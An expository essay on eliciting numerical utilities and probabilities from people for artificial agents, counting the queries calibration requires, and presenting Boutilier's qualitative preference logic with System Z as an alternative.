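# The cost of asking people for numerical utilities and probabilities, and the case for giving artificial agents qualitative preferences

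## Utilities, probabilities and the lottery questions that measure them

Decision theory is the study of how to choose among actions whose results are uncertain. Its standard rule is to pick the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of the possible results' utilities (numbers for how good they are), weighted by their probabilities. People choosing for themselves rarely write down utilities or probabilities. But an artificial agent (any program or robot that selects actions) needs these numbers to follow the rule on someone's behalf, and the obvious source is the person it works for.

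Elicitation means getting preferences or probabilities from a person by asking. It is laborious, and in the 1990s some AI researchers looked for ways to let agents reason directly from remarks people make easily, such as "I prefer tea when it rains". Craig Boutilier, a computer scientist then at the University of British Columbia, made the case for this compactly in *Defeasible Preferences and Goal Derivation* (1994), parts of which had appeared earlier that year in his conference paper *Toward a Logic for Qualitative Decision Theory*. Judging that case requires knowing what numerical utilities and probabilities are for and how people measure them.

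### The robot that cannot find part B

Someone tells a delivery robot to bring parts A and B to a certain location by 5 PM, but the robot cannot find B. In traditional AI planning, a goal describes a state of affairs, and a plan either reaches that state or fails. Bringing A alone at ten past five is therefore a failure, just like staying in the charging dock. A human courier would see that some ways of falling short are better than others. Boutilier's examples include delivering A by itself as close to five as possible, bringing the alternate parts C and D, and waiting until next week. Which of these is best depends on what the user needs the parts for, which the goal doesn't specify.

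The robot lacks a ranking of the alternatives. Suppose the user cares about three features, or attributes, of the result: whether A arrives, whether B arrives, and whether the substitutes C and D arrive. A possible world, or outcome, is one complete way things could turn out, and is fixed by giving every attribute a value. Three yes/no attributes give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible worlds, and *n* of them give 2^*n*. A ranking (an ordinal preference) orders the worlds from better to worse, with ties allowed, but does not measure how much better one is than the next. The usual theory requires the order to be complete, meaning that the person can compare any two worlds, and transitive, meaning that a person who likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, also likes X at least as much as Z.

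If every action has a known result, the agent needs only a ranking of those results. It takes the action that leads to the highest-ranked result it can achieve. For example, if someone likes coffee best, then orange juice, then tea, a robot sent for coffee brings juice when the coffee machine is broken.

When outcomes are uncertain, a ranking may not be enough to choose an action. Suppose it is half past four and the user ranks the realistic results, from best to worst, as A and B delivered, C and D delivered, and nothing delivered. The robot can certainly bring C and D, which are in stock, or it can spend the half hour searching for B, which gives the best result if B turns up and the worst if it doesn't. The ranking doesn't determine which option is better, because the certain result falls between the two possible results of the search. Searching looks sensible if B is almost certain to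 turn up and foolish if B is almost certainly lost. The probability at which the better choice switches depends on how much the user prefers A and B to C and D, compared with how much the user prefers C and D to nothing. The University of Toronto's *2534 Lecture 2*, a set of course notes on utility theory, makes the same point with a drinks robot that has enough charge to check only one place. The notes vary the chance that nobody has made coffee (2, 10, 20 and 95 percent) and add a 5 percent risk of damage in the coffee room against 1 percent at the juice machine. The sensible errand changes with these probabilities, even though the ranking of drinks stays the same.

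Gambles can't be compared by numbering the ranks of their outcomes and averaging them, because an average is meaningful only if the gaps between the numbers are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) demonstrates this with two gambles. One gives even chances of outcomes numbered 2 and 4, and the other gives even chances of outcomes numbered 0 and 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But if the numbers record only an order, the top outcome can be relabelled from 5 to 10. The order stays the same, but the averages are now 3 and 5, so the second gamble looks better.

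### Getting utilities from choices between gambles

Frank Ramsey in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, found a way to give meaning to the gaps between utilities without asking people to introspect about how much more they like one outcome than another. They used lotteries, which are gambles that yield stated outcomes with stated probabilities, to see how much risk a person will accept when giving up a middling outcome for a chance at a better one. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, somebody prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If they would swap Bangkok for a lottery that almost always yields Amsterdam and very occasionally Cardiff, they cannot think Bangkok is much better than Amsterdam. If they would swap only when Cardiff is nearly certain, they must think Bangkok is almost as good as Cardiff.

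The standard gamble makes this exact. Take a traveller who ranks first class above business class and business class above coach. By convention the best outcome gets utility 1 and the worst gets 0, so first class has utility 1 and coach has utility 0. The question is then: "You can have business class for certain, or a gamble that puts you in first class with probability *p* and in coach otherwise. At what *p* would you not mind which you got?" At *p* = 0.95 the traveller would presumably gamble, and at *p* = 0.2 take the business seat. Suppose the point of indifference is a 70 percent chance of first class against a 30 percent chance of coach. The two options are then equally good for the traveller, so they must have the same utility:

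$$u(\text{business}) = 0.7 \times u(\text{first}) + 0.3 \times u(\text{coach}) = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7.$$

The 0.7 is a utility in the full sense (a cardinal preference) because it places business class seven tenths of the way from coach to first. The endpoints 0 and 1 are arbitrary. If coach were 1 and first class were 5, business class would be 3.8, and every decision would be the same. Once someone has chosen a zero and a unit, the rest of the numbers are fixed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Frank Ramsey* lists the Celsius and Fahrenheit temperature scales as examples of the same sort of scale.

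This calculation assumed that the value of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the values of its prizes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that this follows from conditions on preference alone. The argument starts with an arbitrary lottery that yields outcomes $x_1, \dots, x_n$ with probabilities $q_1, \dots, q_n$.

1. For each outcome $x_i$ there is some standard gamble that the person likes exactly as much (this is the continuity condition). Its chance of the best outcome is $u(x_i)$.
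2. Swapping a prize for something the person likes equally well makes the lottery no better or worse. So one can replace every prize by its standard gamble.
3. The lottery is now a gamble over gambles, and every branch ends in either the best outcome or the worst. If the person cares only about the overall odds and takes no pleasure in the extra spin of the wheel, it is equivalent to a single gamble that gives the best outcome with probability $q_1u(x_1) + \dots + q_nu(x_n)$.
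4. Between two gambles on the same best and worst outcome, the person prefers the one with the higher chance of the best.

So the person ranks lotteries by that sum, which is the expected utility. The person doesn't need to have numbers in mind or calculate averages, but the proof does require a ranking that is complete and transitive over lotteries as well as outcomes, which is much more than a ranking of three seats on an aeroplane.

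One answer settles many later choices. An agent can use the traveller's utility of 0.7 for business class to evaluate a standby ticket that the traveller was never asked about. If the ticket gives a 50 percent chance of first class, 40 percent of business and 10 percent of coach, its expected utility is 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.78, so the agent should take it over a confirmed business seat.

The number cannot be compared between people, since two travellers can both answer 0.7 when one hates coach and the other finds it mildly dull. It also reflects the person's attitude to risk. The University of Toronto notes suggest that many people would value a coin toss for $200,000 or nothing at about the same as a certain $40,000, far below its average payout of $100,000. The number should include this attitude when an agent uses it to choose among risky actions, since the agent ought to be as cautious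 as its user. But it also means that an answer of 0.7 does not show that the traveller enjoys business class 70 percent as much as first.

A query, meaning one question put to the person, can take an easier form than the standard gamble. Boutilier, in *2534 Lecture 3*, distinguishes a standard gamble query, in which the person states the number *p*, from a bound query, in which *p* is fixed in advance and the person says only which option they prefer. A car buyer might answer a standard gamble query by saying that a certain car is as good as an 85 percent chance of the best car and a 15 percent chance of the worst. In a bound query, the buyer is given the 0.85 and picks the car or the gamble. People find this easier, but each answer carries much less information. Even if the questioner always asks about the midpoint, each answer only halves the interval in which the utility can lie, so locating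 one utility to within a hundredth takes seven answers, where the standard gamble takes one. Both kinds of query are used for calibration, which means placing outcomes on a common numerical scale.

### Getting probabilities from bets

The question about the traveller's gamble included the odds, but most real uncertainty comes without stated odds. The robot's user may have a feeling about whether part B is in the back storeroom, and the agent needs that feeling expressed as a numerical probability.

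The usual method is to match a bet on the event with a lottery of known odds. Offer the user a choice between a ticket that pays $100 if B is in the storeroom and a ticket that pays $100 with probability *q*, where a wheel or a random number generator supplies the *q*. Then adjust *q* until the user does not mind which ticket to hold. If *P* is the user's own probability for the event, indifference means

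$$P\,u(\$100) + (1-P)\,u(\$0) = q\,u(\$100) + (1-q)\,u(\$0),$$

and as long as the user prefers $100 to nothing, the only solution is *P* = *q*. The utilities drop out, so the method works without anyone having measured what $100 is worth to the user.

This method assumes that the prize is worth the same whether or not the event happens. A user who will have to buy a new part if B is missing may value the $100 more in that case, and the match will then be inaccurate. Ramsey guarded against this by starting from what he called ethically neutral propositions, whose truth makes no difference to the person in itself. He also didn't need a wheel with known odds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes reconstruct his definition using two results that the person does not value equally. One arrangement gives the better result if the proposition is true and the worse if it is false, and the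 other does the reverse. A person who is indifferent between the arrangements gives the proposition a probability of one half. Starting from such a proposition, Ramsey could build a scale of values and then use it to measure other degrees of belief.

Daniel Ellsberg's well-known puzzle shows how the matching can go wrong even with a neutral prize. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are yellow or black in unknown proportion. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". The first choice implies that black has a probability below one third, and the second implies the same of yellow. But black and yellow make up two thirds of the urn, so no set of probabilities fits both choices. People seem to dislike unknown odds in themselves, so a number obtained by matching an event with a wheel may partly reflect that dislike as well as their belief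 about the event.

With both kinds of measurement available, the robot's problem has an answer. Write $P(w \mid a)$ for the probability that action *a* leads to world *w*. The expected utility of *a* is

$$EU(a) = \sum_w P(w \mid a)\,u(w).$$

Suppose "A and B delivered" has utility 1 and "nothing delivered" has utility 0. Suppose also that the user's answer to a standard gamble gives "C and D delivered" a utility of 0.6, and their answer to the betting question gives a 0.4 probability that a search finds B. Searching has an expected utility of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.4, and fetching the substitutes, C and D, has a utility of 0.6, so the robot should fetch them. The user had to supply two numbers for a problem with three outcomes and one uncertain event.

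### Boutilier's four claims

Boutilier's argument concerns larger problems. He makes it in one paragraph of the 1994 report's introduction and a long footnote, which combine four claims that are worth separating.

1. Users do not have numerical utilities and probabilities ready to hand over. They can, however, state comparisons: this is better than that, this is likelier than that.
2. An agent that needs numbers must either receive preferences so complete that it can calculate the numbers from them, or be able to reach the user whenever a question arises.
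3. Calibrating the preference ranking alone, leaving probabilities aside, takes at least about as many queries as there are possible worlds, and that is "in the most fortunate circumstances".
4. Users may not know the answers to the questions, or may be unsure of them.

The claim that people lack ready numbers is weaker than it sounds, because nobody in the tradition of Ramsey and von Neumann supposed that people have them. In that tradition, utilities are derived from comparisons, as Boutilier says at the start of the footnote. The complaint must be that people do not naturally make the comparisons required, which are between outcomes and lotteries with carefully tuned odds.

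An agent with gaps in its instructions must guess or ask the user, who may be in a meeting at half past four. This problem affects agents that use no numbers too, since a robot with a list of plain comparisons can run into two outcomes that the list leaves unranked. Boutilier's own proposal (a logic of preferences and normal expectations) deals with such gaps by assuming that the user has no preferences beyond the stated ones. An agent with numerical utilities could also make assumptions about what the user left out, so the problem does not by itself favour giving up numbers.

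Users may not know the answers for two reasons. A traveller might have a definite preference between business class and the gamble but report it badly, in which case better questions would help. Or the traveller might have no preference to report, in which case any number the agent extracts is partly an artifact of the procedure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether people must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty, and many philosophers deny that rationality requires it.

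In the footnote, Boutilier grants that decision analysis and medical decision making need numerical methods. He maintains only that in many other circumstances the information is "inconvenient or impossible to obtain", or that an agent can decide adequately without it. Some two decades later, the notes for his Toronto course repeated much of the complaint, that there are too many quantities to assess, that the precision required is unreasonable, and that the burden on the user may outweigh the benefit. But the notes recommend a different remedy, which is to keep the utility function and ask easier questions, a few at a time, until the agent can make a decision that is good enough. So one can accept most of Boutilier's 1994 objections to asking for numbers without concluding that agents should do without them.

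The following sections test the four claims, and the remedy Boutilier drew from them, against counting arguments, formal models of preference, studies of people answering such questions, and trials of agents that ask questions or take instructions in words.

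## How many questions a complete calibration takes

The delivery robot needed just two numbers from its user because only three results were possible. Boutilier's third claim is that calibrating a preference ranking takes about as many queries as there are possible worlds, and it applies to an agent that must be ready for any result. The burden is at least as great for rankings as for utilities, which matters for the remedy Boutilier drew from the claim.

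### Gambles, yes/no questions and comparisons

A set of *n* yes/no attributes generates *N* = 2^*n* worlds. With the best and worst worlds fixed at 1 and 0, each of the other *N* − 2 needs its own standard gamble, because the answer for one world does not determine the answer for another. Ten attributes give 1,024 worlds and 1,022 gambles, which take a user about eight and a half hours at 30 seconds each. Twenty attributes give 1,048,574 gambles, which at the same pace take about a year of answering day and night.

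Replacing each gamble with the easier bound queries multiplies the number of questions. Each answer halves the remaining interval, so narrowing a utility to an interval of width ε takes log₂(1/ε) queries. At ε = 1/128, that is seven queries per world, or 7 × 1,022 = 7,154 for ten attributes.

In the worst case, asking about lotteries over dozens of worlds at once takes no fewer questions than asking about one world at a time. Each of the 1,022 utilities can lie in any of 128 intervals, so there are 128^1022 = 2^7154 possible calibrations. A yes/no question splits the remaining calibrations into two groups, and every answer may leave the larger group. Therefore no scheme of yes/no questions is guaranteed to finish in fewer than 7,154 questions.

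Teh and Goldberg (2026), in *Learning Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, prove a general bound on the number of questions needed. In their model, a person accepts a lottery over *m* alternatives if its expected utility reaches a private threshold, and the questioner sees only "accept" or "reject". Learning one person's boundary exactly takes on the order of *m* log(1/ε) questions, where utilities come in steps of ε, and no deterministic method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. Choo, Goldberg and Teh (2026), in *Learning Unanimously Acceptable Lotteries via Queries*, had already given a method that reaches this bound and resembles the standard gamble. The questioner first offers each alternative by itself, then mixes a rejected alternative with an accepted one and searches for the proportion at which the answer changes. Finding *m* − 1 such proportions is enough. Both results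 assume that people answer exactly and consistently.

Suppose the agent needs only a complete ranking, without numbers. This takes the fewest comparisons when somebody has already guessed the ranking correctly. The user can then confirm it by comparing each world with the next one down, which takes *N* − 1 comparisons, or 1,023 for ten attributes. The user can't skip any of these, because if they never compare the worlds in places 500 and 501, for example, swapping those two gives a different ranking that fits every other answer.

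An agent that starts without a guess must ask many more questions. Conitzer (2014) points out in *Eliciting Single-Peaked Preferences Using Comparison Queries* that finding a person's ranking by comparisons is the same problem as sorting a list. There are *N*! possible orders (*N* × (*N* − 1) × … × 1), and each comparison at best halves the number remaining, so the agent needs at least log₂(*N*!) comparisons, or 8,770 for 1,024 worlds. Merge sort, a standard sorting method, needs at most 9,217.

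| What the agent asks for | Formula | 10 attributes | 20 attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gambles for all utilities | *N* − 2 | 1,022 | 1,048,574 |
| Yes/no lottery questions, precision 1/128 | 7(*N* − 2) | 7,154 | 7.3 million |
| Comparisons to confirm a correct guess at the ranking | *N* − 1 | 1,023 | 1,048,575 |
| Comparisons to find an unknown ranking, at least | log₂(*N*!) | 8,770 | 19.5 million |

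So finding the ranking takes more yes/no questions than measuring every utility to within 1/128. The two results are not equivalent, since 128 intervals cannot separate 1,024 worlds and the coarse utilities leave many pairs unordered. But once the agent has the ranking, it needs relatively few further questions to add the utilities. It takes a gamble with a 1/128 chance of the best world and finds where it falls in the ranking. There are 1,023 possible places, so this takes ten yes/no questions. Repeating this for 2/128, 3/128 and so on up to 127/128 brings the total to 127 × 10 = 1,270 questions and gives every world a utility to within 1/128. The ranking took at least 8,770. Most of the questions are therefore needed to put the worlds in order, and an agent that uses no numbers but still wants the full order needs them too.

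Qualitative methods must therefore reduce the number of questions in some other way. A remark such as "I prefer tea when it rains" helps because it covers many worlds at once. If two of the ten attributes are the weather and the drink, there are 256 pairs of rainy worlds that differ only in the drink. The remark settles all of them, provided that the agent may assume it holds whatever the other eight attributes are. This is an assumption about the structure of the user's preferences, and people who work with numerical utilities make similar ones.

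### Why some structure is unavoidable

Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, want a utility function for judging the rules that allocate donor hearts. Each outcome is a list of scores on *d* objectives, such as the years of life gained per heart. A mild assumption is that utility is monotone, meaning that a higher score on one objective, with the rest unchanged, never makes an outcome worse. They show that with only this assumption, finding the outcome that maximises the sum of two people's utilities takes 2^Ω(*d*) bits of information in the worst case, so the requirement grows exponentially with the number of objectives.

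The proof uses a large set of outcomes that monotonicity does not rank. The set has one outcome for every way of choosing half of the objectives, with the same positive score on each chosen objective and zero on the rest. None of these outcomes is at least as good as another on every objective, so a person can like any selection of them and be indifferent to the others without violating monotonicity. Each of the two people has a utility of 1 for the outcomes they like and 0 for the rest. If there is an outcome that both like, it is the best for the pair.

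Finding a common entry on two private lists is known in communication theory as the set disjointness problem. The two parties must exchange a number of bits proportional to the number of items that could be on the lists. Here, there are 252 possible items for ten objectives and 184,756 for twenty. A comparison with three possible answers (the first is better, the second is better, or they are equal) conveys fewer than two bits, so the number of comparisons must also grow exponentially with the number of objectives.

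The argument requires a second person because one person could name a favourite, which takes few bits, whereas neither of two people knows which of their own favourites the other shares. Each person's utility function in the proof only separates outcomes they like from outcomes they don't, so an agent that collected likes and dislikes without any numbers would face the same bound. The result concerns the exact optimum and the worst case, and few people's preferences are likely to be as patternless as the ones in the proof. But an agent that assumes no pattern has no guarantee of finding the best outcome in a reasonable number of questions.

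A linear utility function multiplies each of *d* objectives' scores by a weight and adds up the results, so it is fully determined by *d* weights. Zilberstein and colleagues prove that learning one person's weights to within ε takes at least order *d* log(1/ε) comparisons. If the weights sum to 1, only *d* − 1 of them can be chosen freely, and one can pick roughly (1/ε)^(*d*−1) sets of weights far enough apart that no estimate is within ε of two of them. With three possible answers per comparison, *Q* comparisons can produce at most 3^*Q* different records of answers. If there are fewer records than sets of weights, two sets produce the same record, and the agent's estimate must be off by more than ε for at least one of them. *Q* therefore has to grow at least in proportion to *d* log(1/ε).

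Doubling the objectives from ten to twenty roughly doubles this minimum, while the list of unordered outcomes in the monotone case grows more than 700-fold. The linear minimum is also nearly attainable. Zilberstein and colleagues report that a 2024 algorithm by Ge and colleagues needs on the order of *d* log(*d*/ε) comparisons. In their own study, which had six objectives, Zilberstein and colleagues had participants answer about 40 questions each.

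### Adding up the attributes

Linear utility is a special case of the additive form, which Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, write as

$$u(x_1, \dots, x_n) = u_1(x_1) + u_2(x_2) + \dots + u_n(x_n).$$

Each attribute contributes its own term, whatever values the others take. When outcomes are uncertain, this form depends on additive independence, which means the person cares about the probabilities of each attribute's values separately, and not about which values occur together. The robot's user can test this by comparing two coin tosses. The first delivers both parts on heads and neither on tails. The second delivers only part A on heads and only part B on tails. Each part has a 50 percent chance of arriving under either toss, so additive independence requires the user to be indifferent between them.

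A user who needs both parts to build a single device will not be indifferent. For this user, having both parts has utility 1 and having anything less has utility 0. An additive model that gives each part a weight of 0.5 values A alone at 0.5. The robot would then bring A alone for certain rather than search with a 0.4 probability of finding both parts and a 0.6 probability of finding nothing. The user would have preferred the search.

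If additive independence does hold, a complete calibration takes far fewer questions. Ten yes/no attributes need ten weights, and since the weights sum to 1, nine standard gambles determine them all. Twenty attributes need nineteen gambles, which take under ten minutes at 30 seconds each, instead of a year.

Attributes with more than two levels need extra questions. Suppose an agent is choosing a flight for a traveller who cares about four attributes. Two, including the delay, have five levels each and the other two have three, so there are 5 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 225 possible outcomes. Without any assumption about the structure of the traveller's preferences, the traveller would face 223 standard gambles.

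Under additive independence, the agent first asks about one attribute at a time. For delay, the rest of the flight stays unchanged, the best level counts as 1 and the worst as 0, and the traveller assigns a value to each of the three levels in between. The two five-level attributes need three such local values each and the two three-level attributes need one each, which makes 8. To learn how much each attribute matters compared with the others, the agent also needs the utilities of two whole flights per attribute, one with the attribute at its best level and one with it at its worst, with the other three attributes at a reference level. That adds 8 whole-outcome values, for a total of 16. If the reference flight is worst in every respect, four of these eight flights are identical, which reduces the work further.

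Generalized additive independence, or GAI, is a weaker condition that lets attributes interact within small groups. Utility is still a sum, but each term, called a factor, may cover several attributes, and an attribute may appear in more than one factor:

$$u(x) = u_1(x_{G_1}) + u_2(x_{G_2}) + \dots + u_k(x_{G_k}),$$

where $x_{G_j}$ stands for the values of the attributes in group $G_j$. Suppose that some of the flight's attributes interact, and that a GAI model with three factors fits the traveller's preferences. One joins the two three-level attributes (9 combinations), another joins one of these with a five-level attribute (15 combinations), and the last contains the remaining five-level attribute (5 levels). The best and worst combinations in each factor again serve as the ends of a local scale, which leaves 7 + 13 + 3 = 23 local values. Two whole-outcome values per factor make 6 more.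 The total of 29 is nearly double the additive count and still about an eighth of 223.

The number of questions GAI saves depends on the size of the groups. A factor over *k* yes/no attributes has 2^*k* combinations, so a group of two or three has only four or eight, while a single factor that covers every attribute requires the full table of worlds.

### Structure without numbers

Structure also reduces the number of comparisons needed for a ranking. Conitzer studies single-peaked preferences, which arise when the alternatives lie along a line, such as possible sizes for a budget. The person has a favourite size and, on either side of it, likes a size less the further it is from the favourite. An agent that knows the line can find the favourite by repeatedly asking the person to compare two neighbouring sizes in the middle of the remaining range and keeping the half that contains the preferred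 one. It then works outwards from the favourite. The next-best size is always the nearest unranked one on the left or right, so one comparison settles each place. For *m* alternatives this takes at most *m* − 2 + log₂ *m* comparisons (rounding the logarithm up), which for 1,024 budgets is 1,032 instead of 8,770.

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, need far fewer comparisons because they make a stronger assumption. They place each object at a known point in a space of *d* dimensions and assume that the user prefers objects closer to some ideal point, which the agent doesn't know. The number of possible orders then grows like *m*^(2*d*) instead of *m*!, so with 1,024 objects in two dimensions the counting argument gives a minimum of only about 37 comparisons. Their algorithm uses, on average, at most a constant multiple of *d* log *m* comparisons, but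 it has to choose each one based on earlier answers. If the agent picks comparisons at random, the user will have to answer almost all of the 523,776 possible ones.

Using numbers and assuming structure are thus separate decisions, and assuming structure affects the number of questions much more. With ten yes/no attributes, a numerical agent that assumes additive independence asks nine questions, while an agent that uses no numbers and assumes no structure asks at least 8,770.

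### An independence assumption that saves nothing

Some structural assumptions, such as utility independence, seem helpful but do not reduce the number of questions. An attribute is utility independent of the others if the person's preferences among gambles on that attribute stay the same whatever fixed values the others have. This is weaker than additive independence because part B may be worth more to the user when part A has arrived, as long as having B never becomes worse than not having it.

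Ha and Haddawy (2013), in *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, set out what follows if each attribute is utility independent on its own. Utility then takes a multilinear form, with one scaling constant for every non-empty set *Y* of attributes:

$$u(x) = \sum_{Y \neq \emptyset} k_Y \prod_{i \in Y} u_i(x_i).$$

For the robot's two parts, this is $k_A a + k_B b + k_{AB}\,ab$, where *a* is 1 if A arrives and 0 otherwise, and *b* is 1 if B arrives and 0 otherwise. The constant $k_{AB}$ is what the two parts are worth together beyond the sum of their separate values. For the user who is building one device, $k_A = k_B = 0$ and $k_{AB} = 1$.

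There are $2^n - 1$ such constants. If the attributes are yes/no, the functions $u_i$ require no questions, because the better value gets 1 and the worse gets 0. But ten attributes still need 1,023 constants. The convention that the best world has utility 1 settles one of them and leaves 1,022, the same as the number of standard gambles the agent needed with no structure.

The count falls only if utility independence holds for every group of attributes as well as for each attribute alone. Utility must then be either additive or multiplicative (a product of one term per attribute), and *n* constants are enough. Ha and Haddawy say the analyst must either assume this stronger condition, even when the evidence is against it, or place a heavy burden on everyone involved. They think analysts often choose the assumption. They offer no survey to support this, but they note that practitioners usually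 give up on assessing multilinear functions once there are more than three attributes.

### The same problem for probabilities

The agent also needs to know how likely each world is. A full joint distribution over *n* yes/no variables assigns a probability to each of the 2^*n* worlds. Since these sum to 1, the agent must obtain 2^*n* − 1 of them, which is 1,023 for ten variables. It needs a separate set for every action that changes the probabilities.

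Bayesian networks are the usual way to reduce this. A network is a diagram with arrows between variables, in which no chain of arrows leads back to its start. The variables with arrows into a given variable are its parents. Given the values of its parents, a variable is independent of everything else that does not lie downstream of it, so the joint probability is a product of small pieces:

$$P(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(x_i \mid \text{parents of } x_i).$$

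Whether the robot finds part B might depend on whether B is in the storeroom and whether the storeroom is unlocked. The agent then needs four probabilities of finding B, one for each combination of these conditions. If the day's staffing affects the chance of finding B only by affecting whether the storeroom is unlocked, the agent does not also have to ask how that chance varies with staffing.

A yes/no variable with *k* yes/no parents needs 2^*k* probabilities. Ten such variables with at most two parents each need at most 1 + 2 + 8 × 4 = 35, because a network without loops must contain a variable with no parents, and the next in order can have at most one. With the same limit on parents, twenty variables need at most 75, against more than a million for the full table. The joint probability is a product of one conditional probability per variable, so its logarithm is a sum over small overlapping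 groups of variables, which is also the form of a GAI utility function.

We can estimate many of the probabilities from delivery records or maintenance logs without asking the user, but only the user can say what an outcome is worth to them.

### Getting utility structure from causes

People often build Bayesian networks from what they know about causes, since a variable's direct causes are natural choices for its parents. Vassend (2026), in *A Causal Markov Condition for Value*, proposes using the same causal knowledge to structure utility, where a variable's direct effects (its children in the diagram) play the role that its parents play for probability.

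The central idea is conditional value, the value that *x* adds when *y* is already given: *u*(*x* | *y*) = *u*(*x*, *y*) − *u*(*y*). Vassend's condition is that once a variable's direct effects are given, the value it adds does not depend on anything else, except possibly its own causes. In the paper's main example, an antibiotic can relieve symptoms but can also provoke an adverse reaction, which a certain risk factor makes more likely. Before treatment, the risk factor affects how good an idea the antibiotic is. But once it is given that the symptoms ease and the patient has no reaction, the risk factor no longer affects the value of giving the drug.

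Total utility is then a sum with one term per variable, each depending only on that variable and its direct effects. The agent works backwards from the final effects, asking first about the patient's welfare, then about the length of the hospital stay given welfare, then about symptom relief and the adverse reaction given both of those, and last about the drug itself. A yes/no variable with *c* direct effects needs 2^(1+*c*) values. Ten such variables with at most two direct effects each therefore need at most 10 × 8 = 80 values, compared with 1,024 for a full table. The agent must also put the separate terms on a common scale, as in the flight example.

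Vassend's condition applies only if the diagram includes every shared effect of the variables in it. For example, someone may think the value of drinking orange juice has nothing to do with their medication, when in fact the two interact to cause a nasty side effect that the diagram leaves out. Adding the side effect fixes the model, and the agent then has to revise only the terms for that variable and its direct causes. A more basic limitation is that a given user's values may not meet the condition, which is a standard for how a person's values should fit their causal beliefs. An agent that relies on it may therefore correct the user's preferences when it was only supposed to learn them.

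### Hard questions and unchecked assumptions

Some questions are harder to answer than others. Abdellaoui and Gonzales give the example of choosing between a Dell and an Apple computer, which is fairly easy if the two have the same processor, disk, screen, memory and price, and much harder if they differ in all of these. A standard gamble over worlds with ten attributes can be harder still, since the user must weigh one ten-part description against a lottery between two others. Counting questions therefore understates the effort that additive and GAI models save, because most of their questions vary only a few attributes at a time.

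The same consideration partly restores Boutilier's case. The 8,770 comparisons that find a ranking involve no odds, so a user might find them easier than the 7,154 lottery questions that measure utilities. Experiments on people would be needed to show how much easier.

Counting questions also cannot show whether an independence assumption is true of the user. Ten yes/no attributes have 1,023 multilinear constants, and additive independence means that all but ten of them are zero. A test like the one with the two coin tosses yields one equation among the constants, so checking all 1,013 zeros takes about as many questions as the calibration that the assumption was meant to avoid. An analyst can test the 45 pairs of attributes, holding the other eight at some ordinary level, and hope that larger groups do not interact. Beyond that, an agent has to assume the structure without testing it or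 infer it from what it knows about the domain. The same is true of an agent that reasons from "I prefer tea when it rains".

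## Boutilier's logic of preferences and normal expectations

Finding a complete ranking of 1,024 worlds takes at least 8,770 comparisons. With Boutilier's method, an agent can construct one from two remarks. The agent treats each remark as a constraint on the ranking and fills in the rest by a fixed rule. It then combines the ranking with what it expects to be true to work out what to do.

### General preferences and their exceptions

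The method starts from a complete ranking of possible worlds. Boutilier writes a conditional preference as *I*(*B*|*A*), read "ideally *B*, given *A*". It holds when *B* is true in all of the most preferred worlds in which *A* is true. For example, *I*(tea|rain) is true if the user has tea in all of the highest-ranked rainy worlds. It can be true even if a rainy world with coffee and a warm office ranks above a rainy world with tea and a cold office, because the ranking below the best rainy worlds doesn't matter. Without a condition, *I*(*B*) means that *B* is true in all of the best worlds overall.

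This definition allows a general preference to coexist with exceptions. Suppose a user would ideally leave the umbrella at home, *I*(no umbrella), but would ideally have it if it rains, *I*(umbrella|rain). These preferences are consistent because the first concerns the best worlds overall and the second concerns the best rainy worlds, whereas the flat commands "don't bring the umbrella" and "bring it if it rains" would conflict when it rains. Exceptions can have exceptions too. One of Boutilier's examples is a person who prefers coffee, but prefers tea if the urn is empty and coffee will take a while, and prefers coffee despite the wait if it is also late at night. Boutilier's logic, called CO, forbids only preferring both *B* and not-*B* under the same condition, unless the condition is impossible.

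The agent can also deduce from the two umbrella remarks that the user prefers dry weather, which the user has not mentioned. If one of the best worlds were rainy, it would also be one of the best rainy worlds, so by the second remark the user would have an umbrella in it. But by the first remark, the user has no umbrella in any of the best worlds, so all of them must be dry.

### Filling in the rest of the ranking

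Deduction alone often leaves the agent unable to act. Suppose a user says that blemished parts should ideally be painted, and the agent encounters a blemished part bound for a particular warehouse. The agent cannot deduce that it should paint the part, because the user might have an exception for that warehouse. Painting also requires moving a piece of equipment to one of three places, and the agent cannot deduce that any of them is acceptable.

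Boutilier fills the gaps with System Z, a method Judea Pearl published in 1990 for reasoning with rules of thumb such as "birds fly". Applied to preferences, it makes every world as preferred as the user's statements allow. A world violates *I*(*B*|*A*) if *A* is true in it and *B* is false. The procedure has three steps.

1. For each statement, look for a world in which its condition and its preferred result are both true and which violates none of the statements. If there is one, the statement gets priority 0.
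2. Set those statements aside and repeat the test among the remaining ones, which get priority 1, then 2, and so on. Exceptions end up with higher priority than the general preferences they override.
3. Put the worlds that violate nothing at the top. Place every other world by the highest-priority statement it violates, and the higher that priority, the lower the world ranks.

In the umbrella example, a dry world without an umbrella violates neither remark, so *I*(no umbrella) gets priority 0. Satisfying *I*(umbrella|rain) in the rain requires having the umbrella, which violates the first remark, so *I*(umbrella|rain) gets priority 1. Dry worlds without an umbrella therefore rank highest, all worlds with an umbrella tie in the middle, and rainy worlds without one rank lowest.

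If rain and the umbrella are two of ten yes/no attributes, this ranks all 1,024 worlds, with 256 at the top, 512 in the middle and 256 at the bottom. The agent has asked no questions because it assumes that the user has no preferences beyond the stated ones and their consequences. Boutilier calls this assumption "only preferring". If the user also cares about one of the other eight attributes, the ranking is wrong, and the agent cannot tell. Boutilier's definitions also permit an agent to avoid this risk by accepting only conclusions that hold in every ranking consistent with the remarks, but the agent is then unable to paint the part, as before.

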